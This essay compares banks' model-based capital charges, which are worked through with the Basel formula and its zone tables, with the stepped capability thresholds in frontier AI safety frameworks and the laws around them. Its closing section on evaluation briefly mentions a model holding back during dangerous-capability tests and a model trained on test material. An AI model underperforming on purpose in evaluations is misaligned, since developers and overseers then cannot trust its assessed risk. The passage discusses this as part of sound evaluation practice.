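# Continuous capital charges and discrete deployment gates as outputs of risk self-assessment

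## Two uses of a firm's own risk estimate

Banks and the developers of the most capable AI models both assess the risks of their own business, and people outside the firm depend on those assessments, but the two fields use them differently. A large bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula turns that estimate into the amount of capital the bank must have against the loan. An AI developer assesses whether a new model has a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the finding determines whether stricter protections apply, or whether the company may release the model at all.

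Suppose that each firm underestimates its risk by a tenth. The bank ends up with slightly too little capital. Using German loan data, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) report in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that, for a borrower with the median estimated chance of default (0.38 per cent within a year), raising the estimate by 22 per cent raises required capital by 12.5 per cent. At that rate, an error of a tenth lowers the requirement by roughly a twentieth. The developer's error changes nothing if the model is well short of the danger level or far past it. But if the model is just past that level, the developer releases it without a whole set of safeguards that the company's own policy called for.

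### Bank capital and internal models

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes to others, chiefly depositors, and partly with shareholders' money, or equity, which makes up most of its capital. A bank with €100 million of loans might have €92 million of deposits and €8 million of equity. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, equity falls to €3 million and the depositors lose nothing. If they fail to repay €10 million, the equity is gone and the depositors, a deposit insurer or the taxpayer must cover the remaining €2 million. Capital absorbs losses but doesn't make borrowers more likely to repay. The bank has lent out its capital along with the rest of its funding, though people often speak of capital as cash held in reserve.

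Without regulation, banks would probably hold less capital than is good for everyone else. Behn and colleagues attribute this to the safety nets around banking, such as deposit insurance, central bank support and the expectation of a bailout. These help to prevent runs, but they also encourage banks to borrow more and take more risk than society would want. A capital requirement forces the owners to put more of their own money at stake. This has some preventive effect because it makes them more cautious about risky loans, but it doesn't make the loans themselves any safer.

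Under Basel I, the first of the international standards for bank capital, regulators sorted assets into a few broad categories and set one flat charge for each. A loan to a very solid company could require as much capital as a loan to a shaky one, which put safe lending at a disadvantage. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose between a standard approach that doesn't use their own estimates and internal models, which are statistical models the bank builds to estimate, among other things, each borrower's probability of default (PD). A loan with a higher PD gets a higher weight. Required capital is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by its weight. Behn and colleagues compare this to a tax on pollution, with the charge rising as the risk rises. The argument for letting banks supply the estimates is that they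 have the loan files and repayment histories, and that a regulator's categories will always be cruder than what a lender knows about its own customers.

The supervisor approves the bank's model rather than re-estimating the risk of each loan. In Germany, a bank needed separate approval for each portfolio, and supervisors withheld it until they were comfortable that the model was reliable, which often meant waiting for more data. An approved model's estimates fed directly into the bank's capital requirement. Many banks run more than 100 of these models, with thousands of parameters that risk managers must keep validating and recalibrating under supervision. The expense kept smaller regional banks on the standard approach. Basel III, the later revision, keeps internal models and adds some corrections.

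### Frontier AI safety frameworks

The closest thing in AI to a bank's risk model is a frontier AI safety framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these frameworks as developers' plans for evaluating, monitoring and controlling their most advanced models before and during deployment. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models.

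Such a framework centers on a conditional promise that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will apply a set of safeguards. One threshold might be that the model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon. Some safeguards protect against misuse, such as limits on who gets access and classifiers (smaller models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers). Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model without any restrictions. Anthropic (2026), which announces the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes safeguards grouped into sets called AI Safety Levels, with a model moving to the next, stricter set if it exceeded certain capability levels. Other developers attach harsher consequences to their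 upper levels. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, OpenAI halts further development at its "Critical" level until its safeguards and security controls meet a matching standard, and Meta does not release a model that it rates "High".

A gate is a rule that turns a risk assessment into one of a few outcomes. The developer writes the rule, sets its thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. Who makes the decision within the company may depend on the stakes. NVIDIA's framework has five risk scores. Engineering teams document the results at the lower scores, a business unit leader must approve at the fourth, and an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve at the fifth. Little outside the company resembles a bank supervisor's approval of a bank's risk model. Bengio and colleagues report that external checks on whether developers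 follow their frameworks remain limited and that no standardised external audit exists.

A firm can be wrong "by a tenth" about a probability of default, which can be checked after a year by counting the defaults, but dangerous capability mostly has no unit. A few frameworks, such as those of xAI and Magic, set thresholds as benchmark scores, but Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Most thresholds are written descriptions, so people have to argue about whether a model fits them. Anthropic admits to a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. In such cases it has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The February 2026 revision of its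 policy also loosened the link between threshold and safeguard by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from a more ambitious scheme that it recommends to the whole industry.

### Company policy and law

This practice began as voluntary policy, and Anthropic still calls its framework voluntary. The European Union, California and New York have since written parts of it into law. Broadly, the two state laws require a large developer to publish and follow a framework. They let the developer set the thresholds.

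California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its own thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The statute defines the catastrophe it covers as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it does not set the level of capability at which a developer must act or specify what the developer must then do.

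The developer may also change its own gate. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A bank cannot change the capital formula because it dislikes the result. The law does forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer may well be able to choose the more comfortable of two defensible readings without breaking the law.

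New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), brought it into line with the Californian law. The wording on thresholds in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost identical to California's. An office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, will run the Act and can write further rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework commits a violation, so its policy becomes enforceable at whatever level of strictness it chose. Neither state law gives an official the job of approving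 a developer's evaluations before release.

An Illinois law, also due to start in 2027, adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a second RAISE Act, which New York legislators have proposed but not enacted, with daily fines and annual outside audits. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would set federal rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. At the start of December 2026, one of its sponsors was revising it to override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

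The European Union has gone further on enforcement. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models itself and restrict access to the market. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

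The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act is a voluntary way for a provider to meet the Act's obligations. For the most advanced models, it covers evaluation, risk assessment, mitigation and security. A provider that follows it writes a Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must state, among other things, who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. So European law addresses who makes the determination. The developer still makes the first judgement, but a public authority can act against a model if it disagrees.

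### Slopes and steps

The bank's rule and the developer's rule can both be drawn as a line on a graph, with the firm's risk estimate on the horizontal axis and the resulting obligation on the vertical axis. This line is the output rule, which gives the firm's obligation for each estimate. The bank's line slopes upward, so any rise in the estimate raises the charge, and the steepness at a given point shows how much a small error there changes the charge. The developer's line is a step, flat except for a jump at the threshold.

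Suppose capability did come as a score from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 50, and a developer's tests underestimated it by a tenth. A model with a true score of 30 would be measured at 27 and one with a true score of 80 at 72, so both would still get the right treatment. The developer would misclassify only models with true scores from 50 up to about 55.6 (50 divided by 0.9), and those models would go without the entire set of safeguards. Under a bank's continuous capital charge, by contrast, every loan with an underestimated PD gets a charge that is a little too low.

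Neither shape is inherent to its industry. Basel I set flat charges for broad categories, so its requirements rose in steps, as they do in a framework with four or five risk levels. The requirements also differ in kind. A bank's is an amount of capital to cover losses after they occur, while a developer's is mostly a set of measures meant to make harm less likely.

Step-shaped rules create their own problems near the threshold. A cliff effect is a large change in obligation caused by a small change in the measured quantity. In the example, the model needs no extra safeguards at a score of 49 and all of them at 51. Bunching is an excess of firms reporting values just on the favourable side of a threshold, as when a law starts to apply at revenue of $500 million and a surprising number of firms report $495 million. Shading, which can occur without a threshold, means reporting a risk as lower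 than one's best estimate or choosing a method because it gives a lower figure. A bank shades if it has two acceptable ways to estimate a PD and adopts one because it requires less capital. A developer shades if it stops looking for better ways to draw out a model's abilities once the score is safely under 50.

The comparison raises three questions. How much harm does an error of a given size do under a continuous charge and under a discrete gate? Where does each rule give a firm reason to misreport, and by how much? Would AI safety improve if obligations rose in smaller increments as the assessed risk rose? The last idea has already drawn some official and corporate interest. The California legislature wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and Anthropic has set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder" of policies that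 scale with risk.

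## How a bank's risk estimate becomes a capital charge

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, wrote the formula that sets how steeply a bank's capital charge rises with its risk estimate. The formula is part of the Committee's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, which lets banks use internal models for their loans. The Committee has no legal power, so each country turns its standards into national law, often late and with changes.

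### The inputs and the formula

A bank needs four numbers to calculate the capital charge for a loan to a company. It estimates the probability of default (PD) for each rating grade, assuming normal business conditions. Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the debt that the bank would lose after selling any collateral. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at default, including any unused credit it would probably have drawn by then. Effective maturity (M) is roughly the remaining life of the loan in years.

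Every bank that uses the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach estimates its own probabilities of default. Only banks on the advanced version also estimate loss given default and exposure at default, while the others use values that supervisors set. In its current chapter on these inputs, the Basel Committee bars banks from using the advanced version for some kinds of borrower.

Multiplying PD, LGD and exposure gives the expected loss. A €100 million loan with a PD of 1 per cent and an LGD of 45 per cent has an expected loss of €450,000 a year. Banks treat this as a cost of doing business and cover it with the interest they charge and with provisions, which are money set aside for bad loans. Capital is for years when losses are far above average, so the formula has to estimate losses in a very bad year from those in an average one.

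The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) bases the formula on a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. Oldrich Vasicek extended this model to a portfolio of loans. Each company's asset value depends partly on its own luck and partly on one factor that all companies share, roughly the state of the economy. In a large portfolio of small loans, the companies' individual luck averages out, so the default rate depends only on the shared factor. The formula therefore takes the bank's average PD and calculates the default rate if the economy became as bad as it does once in a thousand years.

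The capital requirement K, as a fraction of the exposure, is:

K = [LGD × N( G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999) ) − PD × LGD] × [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b)

The two remaining terms depend on the PD:

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

The symbols work as follows.

- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one) comes out at or below x. G goes the other way, from a probability to the matching x. So G(PD) gives the point on the bell curve below which the company defaults, and G(0.999), about 3.09, gives the severity of the bad year.
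- R is the asset correlation, or how closely the company's fortunes follow the economy. It runs from 24 per cent for the safest borrowers down to 12 per cent for the riskiest.
- PD × LGD is the expected loss, which the formula subtracts because provisions should already cover it.
- M and b together make the maturity adjustment, which raises the charge for longer loans. The natural logarithm, ln, makes b larger when the PD is low.

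The bank then multiplies K by 12.5 and by the exposure to get risk-weighted assets. The 12.5 is the reciprocal of the 8 per cent minimum capital ratio, so 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets equals K times the exposure. The risk weight is 12.5 × K written as a percentage.

Supervisors chose the correlations using default data from the G10 countries and some intuition. The correlation, R, falls as the PD rises because a weak company usually fails from its own problems, while a strong one tends to fail only when the whole economy is in trouble. The maturity adjustment raises the charge for longer loans because they can lose value if the borrower deteriorates without defaulting. The increase is larger for very safe borrowers because their credit quality has more room to decline.

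The Committee also wanted the charge on a loan to be the same whichever bank makes it. That lets a bank calculate each charge separately and add them up, but the total does not reflect whether the portfolio is well diversified or has half its lending in a single industry. The Committee calibrated the formula for well-diversified banks and left supervisors to deal with less diversified ones case by case.

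The 99.9 per cent level means that losses should exceed a bank's capital only once in a thousand years on average. The Committee chose such a high figure because part of what then counted as capital absorbs losses less well than equity, and because banks' estimates of PD, LGD and exposure would inevitably contain errors. The charge therefore already includes some allowance for these errors, although nobody can tell how large that allowance is.

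### A €100 million loan

For example, a bank might hold a €100 million loan to a large company, with a loss given default (LGD) of 45 per cent and a maturity of 2.5 years. The bank estimates the probability of default (PD) at 1.00 per cent.

At that PD the correlation R is 19.3 per cent. G(PD) is −2.33, and the expression inside N is −1.08, which corresponds to a probability of 14.0 per cent. So if one company in a hundred defaults in a normal year, fourteen would default in the once-in-a-thousand-years recession. At an LGD of 45 per cent, the loss on the loan would average €6.31 million. Subtracting the expected loss of €0.45 million leaves €5.86 million.

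That would be the charge on a one-year loan. For a maturity of 2.5 years, the charge is 1.26 times as large, or €7.39 million. The risk weight is then 92.3 per cent, which matches the 92.32 per cent in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), an annex to the older Basel II rules. For a five-year loan, the charge would be €9.92 million.

Suppose the bank estimates the PD at 0.75 per cent and changes nothing else. The default rate in the bad year falls to 12.2 per cent, the loss net of expected loss falls to €5.14 million, and the maturity adjustment rises slightly to 1.29. The charge is €6.62 million and the risk weight is 82.8 per cent, again matching the table.

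| | PD of 1.00% | PD of 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (R) | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Default rate in the bad year | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| Expected loss | €0.45m | €0.34m |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Capital at 8% | €7.39m | €6.62m |

Cutting the PD by a quarter therefore reduces the capital by about a tenth, or €0.76 million. If the true PD is 1.00 per cent, the bank holds that much too little capital. It will also have understated its expected loss by a little over €0.11 million and may have set aside too little in provisions, so the full gap is closer to €0.88 million.

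The LGD has a stronger effect than the PD. Capital is directly proportional to the LGD, so lowering it from 45 to 40 per cent, a cut of a ninth, reduces the charge on the 1.00 per cent loan to €6.56 million. That is slightly less than the charge after cutting the PD by a quarter. This effect makes the "advanced" permission valuable to a bank and sensitive for its supervisor. The Committee considered a standard formula for converting average LGDs into the higher LGDs expected in a recession, but decided that banks' methods were still changing too much, so it told banks to estimate recession LGDs themselves.

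### Errors at low and high PDs

The risk weight rises with the PD, but ever more slowly, so the curve is concave. The Committee's table for the same type of loan shows how much capital a bank saves by reporting half the true PD.

| True PD | Risk weight | Capital on €100m | Capital if the bank reports half the PD | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37m | €1.57m | €0.80m (34%) |
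| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57m | €3.96m | €1.61m (29%) |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39m | €5.57m | €1.82m (25%) |
| 2.00% | 114.86% | €9.19m | €7.39m | €1.80m (20%) |
| 10.00% | 193.09% | €15.45m | €11.99m | €3.46m (22%) |

An error of a given number of percentage points changes the capital charge most when the PD is low. Reporting a PD of 0.05 per cent instead of 0.10 per cent saves €0.80 million of capital. Understating a PD of 1.00 per cent by the same 0.05 points saves only about €0.14 million, because the curve is nearly six times flatter there. Large banks have a lot of lending at low PDs, where defaults are too rare to show quickly whether an estimate is right.

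Halving a low PD removes a larger share of the charge than halving a high one, as the last column shows, but the charge is small to begin with. In euros, halving a PD of 10 per cent reduces the charge by more than four times as much as halving a PD of 0.10 per cent. Errors at low PDs therefore have the largest effect per percentage point of error and relative to the capital behind the loan, but not always the largest effect in euros.

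The Basel Committee has limited the problem at the lowest PDs by setting a minimum PD, which is 0.05 per cent under the current framework for all loans except those to governments. Under Basel II the minimum was 0.03 per cent, where the risk weight was 14.44 per cent. For a loan at the minimum PD, the change raised the charge from €1.16 million to €1.57 million. An estimate below the minimum does not reduce the charge any further.

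### Trading risk and backtesting

Banks also need capital against falls in the market value of the bonds, shares and derivatives they trade. For most banks, this is a much smaller item. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) puts it at an average of 5.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets for 37 banks with data from the end of 2017. But banks can compare their estimates with actual results every trading day, and the Committee has used this to build a penalty for poor forecasts into the charge.

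The main loss measure is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes. It replaced value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed with only a small probability, such as 1 per cent. Value at risk doesn't measure how large losses get beyond that point, so a bank could take positions with rare but ruinous losses without raising its capital requirement. The bank calibrates expected shortfall to a period of market stress and assumes that it needs 10 to 120 days to exit a position, depending on how easily the asset sells. It calculates the measure once with full credit for diversification across types of risk and once with none, then averages the two results.

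The Basel Committee then requires the bank to multiply the average of this measure over the previous 60 days by at least 1.5. If the latest daily figure is higher than the result, the bank uses the latest figure. There are separate charges for defaults and for risks with too little market data to model.

The multiplier depends on backtesting, which compares the bank's forecasts with what happened. Backtesting still uses a one-day value at risk at the 99 per cent level. Losses should exceed this forecast on two or three days out of 250 trading days. The bank counts each of those days as an exception, along with any day for which it can't produce the figures. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the following multipliers.

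| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Charge if average expected shortfall is €100m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | €150m |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | €170m |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | €176m |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | €183m |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | €188m |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | €192m |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | €200m |

These are the values in the current Basel Framework. Not every bank uses them yet, because the European Union decided in 2025 to postpone the new trading-risk rules until January 2027. Under the older rules, the multiplier ranged from 3 to 4.

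The largest increase in the table comes at the fifth exception, which raises this bank's capital charge by €20 million. The sixth adds €6 million. If exceptions occur independently from one day to the next, an honest bank with an accurate model still has about an 11 per cent chance of five or more in a year. The test also misses bad models. If losses exceed the forecast on 2 per cent of days, twice as often as they should, the bank still has about a 44 per cent chance of staying in the green zone. Small increases suit a test this noisy, so the jump at the fifth exception looks rather large.

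In the red zone the supervisor must raise the multiplier and may withdraw permission to use the model. The Basel Committee describes the add-on as an incentive to keep the model's predictions accurate, but accepts that comparing predictions with results doesn't work for rare losses. Banks with trading models for default risk calculate a loss at the 99.9 per cent level over one year, and no bank will ever have the thousands of years of results needed to check it. Supervisors have to rely on indirect checks instead, such as stress tests and changing the assumptions to see how much the estimate changes.

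### Steps in the bank rules

The Basel Committee makes supervisory approval a condition of using the IRB approach, so approval is itself a gate. A bank must meet requirements on rating system design, corporate governance, the validation of estimates and other matters, both at the start and for as long as it uses the approach. Without approval, the standard risk weight for a company with no external credit rating is 100 per cent, so the €100 million loan needs €8.00 million of capital whatever the bank believes about the borrower. With approval, the loan needs €6.62 million at a PD of 0.75 per cent and €11.99 million at a PD of 5 per cent. A bank with good borrowers therefore has much more to gain from approval than a bank with weak ones.

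The formula itself contains some discrete steps. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* raises the correlation by a quarter for loans to regulated financial institutions with assets of $100 billion or more, because these institutions tend to get into trouble together. This lifts the charge on a €100 million loan from €7.39 million to €9.44 million at a PD of 1.00 per cent, with the other terms as before. A lender therefore needs 28 per cent more capital for the loan when the borrower's assets grow from $99 billion to $100 billion. The same chapter's adjustment for small companies is continuous. It lowers the correlation by four percentage points for a borrower with annual sales of €5 million or less, and the reduction shrinks steadily to zero at €50 million.

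The output floor limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets under its approved models, then again under the standardised approaches. If the first total is less than 72.5 per cent of the second, the bank must use 72.5 per cent of the second total instead. The Committee agreed the floor in December 2017 and scheduled it to phase in by 2028, though countries have set their own dates.

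Suppose a bank makes only loans like the one above, all to companies without a rating. Its standardised weight is 100 per cent, so its modelled average cannot count for less than 72.5 per cent. The formula reaches that figure at a PD of about 0.55 per cent. If the bank lowers its PDs from 1.00 to 0.75 per cent, its requirement falls as before. If it lowers them from 0.50 to 0.25 per cent, its requirement stays at €5.80 million per loan, although the formula alone would have allowed €3.96 million. The requirement still changes without a jump, but it is flat at PDs below about 0.55 per cent. In that range, the bank cannot reduce its requirement by understating its PDs further, and it has no capital reason to prefer a very safe borrower to a fairly safe one. For a bank with mixed business, the floor applies to the total rather than to each loan, so low weights in one portfolio can still offset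 high ones in another.

The capital ratios are also thresholds. A bank's common equity, the best-quality capital, must be at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and its total capital at least 8 per cent. Any shortfall in either, however small, is a breach. Basel III adds a conservation buffer of 2.5 per cent above the minimum, so a bank needs common equity of 7 per cent to avoid restrictions. A bank inside the buffer must retain a larger share of its earnings as its ratio falls.

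| Common equity ratio | Share of earnings the bank must retain |
|---|---|
| Above 7.0% | None |
| 6.375–7.0% | 40% |
| 5.75–6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125–5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5–5.125% | 100% |

A small change in a bank's risk estimates can abruptly restrict its payouts. Suppose a bank has €7.1 billion of common equity and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 7.1 per cent. It revises its PDs upwards, and its risk-weighted assets rise by 2 per cent. The ratio falls to 6.96 per cent, which is below the buffer threshold. If the bank earned €1 billion, it may now pay out no more than €600 million in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. Banks usually keep some capital above the buffer to avoid this. The largest banks also face surcharges, set in separate bands, for their importance to the financial system.

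### The amber zone for trading desks

Regulators have sometimes softened a step in capital charges after finding it too steep to use well. Before the 2007–09 financial crisis, a supervisor unhappy with a bank's trading model could in principle send the bank back to the standardised approach. But that approach was so crude that switching could greatly increase the capital a big trading bank needed, out of proportion to the problems with its model. The Basel Committee acknowledges that supervisors had trouble making banks switch at short notice.

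The Committee's January 2016 reform dealt with part of this by having supervisors approve or reject models one trading desk at a time (a desk is a group of traders with a common strategy). A failure at one desk would no longer change the treatment of the whole bank. To keep its approval, each desk had to pass two tests, one of which was backtesting. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level, or more than 30 at the 97.5 per cent level, would move to the standardised approach.

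The other was the profit-and-loss attribution test. A bank often measures risk with a simpler model than the one it uses to value its trades, and the simpler model can leave risks out. The test compares the daily profits and losses that the two models produce for the same positions. In the 2016 version, a trading desk either passed or failed, and a desk that failed could no longer use its risk model.

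Two years later, the Basel Committee conceded in *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) that the test's measures did not reliably pick out deficient models and that the month of data it used might be too short to represent a model's performance. It also said that sending a desk straight back to the standardised approach could make the desk's capital requirement very volatile. The Committee proposed using a year of data, new measures and a "traffic light" with a zone between pass and fail. It adopted the change in January 2019, citing the need "to reduce potential cliff effects in capital requirements".

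The Basel Committee now uses two measures to compare the daily results from the two models. The Spearman correlation measures how similarly the days rank, from worst to best, under the two models. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of daily results, so a lower value means the distributions are more alike.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
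|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 (the desk must meet both conditions) | Desk uses its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Desk uses its model, and the bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 (either is enough) | Desk uses the standardised approach |

The surcharge is half the gap between the standardised and modelled charges for all desks in the green and amber zones, multiplied by the amber desks' share of the standardised charge. For example, if the standardised charge is €200 million, the modelled charge is €140 million, and one amber desk accounts for a quarter of the standardised charge, the surcharge is 0.5 × €60 million × 0.25, or €7.5 million. If that desk were in the red zone, the bank would have to apply the full standardised charge of €50 million to it. Ignoring diversification, that would be an increase of €15 million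 if the desk accounted for a quarter of the modelled charge.

So amber costs the bank about half as much as red. The Committee has replaced one jump of €15 million with two of €7.5 million, which is an improvement, but the charge is still flat within the amber zone. A desk with a correlation of 0.79 pays the same as one with 0.71. The return to green is deliberately slow, requiring both green results and a satisfactory year of backtesting, so that desks don't switch zones from one quarter to the next. The change in the data may have helped as much as the new zone, because a test based on 250 days will put fewer sound desks on the wrong side of any threshold than a test based on about 20.

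### The Federal Reserve's stress capital buffer

The United States made a similar change to its annual stress test, involving much larger sums. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Board began projecting how much each large bank would lose in a severe hypothetical recession. It then deducted the bank's planned dividends and share buybacks, and compared the lowest projected capital ratio with the regulatory minimum. If the ratio fell short, the Board could object to the bank's capital plan, and the bank could then make only the payouts the Board allowed. A bank with a projected common equity ratio of 4.6 per cent passed, while one with 4.4 per cent could have its plan blocked. Banks that expected a bad result could reduce their planned payouts once before the decision.

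In March 2020 the Board adopted a final rule that replaced this quantitative objection with a stress capital buffer. The Board calculates the buffer as the fall in the bank's common equity ratio from the start of the severe scenario to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5 per cent, and the bank must meet it throughout the year, on top of the 4.5 per cent minimum.

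If a bank's ratio falls from 12.0 to 8.6 per cent in the scenario and its dividends come to 0.6 per cent, its buffer is 4.0 per cent and it needs a ratio of 8.5 per cent before any surcharges. If the projected fall is 0.2 points larger, the requirement rises by 0.2 points. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that means another $1 billion of equity, which is expensive but doesn't turn a pass into a fail. The Board said it wanted to combine the stress test with the ordinary capital rules in one simpler system and to fit each bank's requirement more closely to its risk. A bank that drops into its buffer faces limits on payouts that tighten in stages, much like those in the Basel table above.

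The Board runs the projections on its own models, using data from the banks, so a bank cannot lower its buffer by adjusting a PD in its internal model, as it can lower its capital charge under the IRB approach. It can still lower its buffer by holding more of the assets for which the Board's models project low losses.

A drawback of the new rule was that every change in a bank's stress test results changed its capital requirement, whereas most such changes would not alter a pass-or-fail decision. The results vary from year to year, partly because the Board changes the scenario and its models. In April 2025 the Board proposed averaging the results of two consecutive years and giving banks until the following January, rather than October, to comply with a new buffer. If a bank's projected fall were 3 points in two successive years and then 4 points, its buffer would at first rise by half a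 point instead of a full point. The Board said it wanted to reduce volatility and did not intend to materially change the overall level of capital.

Averaging slows the response to real changes in risk as well as to noise. If a bank became much riskier, for one year half of its buffer would still reflect its old business.

In October 2025 the Board went further and proposed to publish its models and scenarios for public comment, after withholding much of the detail for years. More openness helps outsiders find mistakes in the models and helps banks work out which assets require the least capital. In February 2026 the Board voted to keep the existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments before calculating new ones.

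## How an AI evaluation becomes a release or safeguard decision

A bank that knows a loan's PD, LGD, exposure and maturity can calculate the capital charge with a formula, and its supervisor would get the same answer. No such formula connects an AI model's test scores to the decision to release it. Staff run tests, write up the results and recommend a course of action, which executives accept or reject. The process uses numbers at several points, but somebody has to judge what each one means.

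### From a threat scenario to a release

A developer starts with a threat scenario, an account of how its model could contribute to a disaster. In biology, the usual scenario is that someone with a little scientific training uses the model to make and release a known pathogen. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a scenario counts only if the harm is severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI therefore quantifies the size of the loss but assesses its likelihood in words.

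OpenAI also sets thresholds for a risk only if it can measure the ability behind it. In April 2025 it moved nuclear weapons out of the categories that have thresholds, partly because nobody can fully study how to build them without classified information. A developer can only build a gate for what it can test, so even a very serious risk can have no gate.

The next step is to set the capability threshold. OpenAI has two for each category. In biology, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole process of making one through connected laboratory equipment without human help. The people who apply the definition decide how much help is "meaningful".

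Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to a numerical one. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also crosses if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if effective computing power, which counts gains from both better algorithms and more hardware, normally grows ninefold in a year, double the pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

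The arithmetic is exact, but someone must estimate how fast progress would have been without automation and decide what caused the change. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, AI tools that greatly speed up research don't meet the second condition if other obstacles slow overall progress by as much.

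Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a real terrorist, so developers use proxies. OpenAI runs automated tests, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. For each test, it sets in advance a score that indicates a model may have reached the threshold. That score is the process's closest equivalent to a bank's probability of default (PD). If the results are inconclusive, the company can order slower checks, such as studies in a working laboratory or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

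Proxy tests lose value as models improve. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only that the model is at least as good as the test can measure. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra had been trained on the test's material. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently.

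A score also depends on how hard the testers try. Drawing out a model's full ability, which developers call elicitation, can mean removing its refusals, giving it software tools, or letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings, but still treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find better methods. If a model holds back during a test, the company plans either to find a method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound on its ability.

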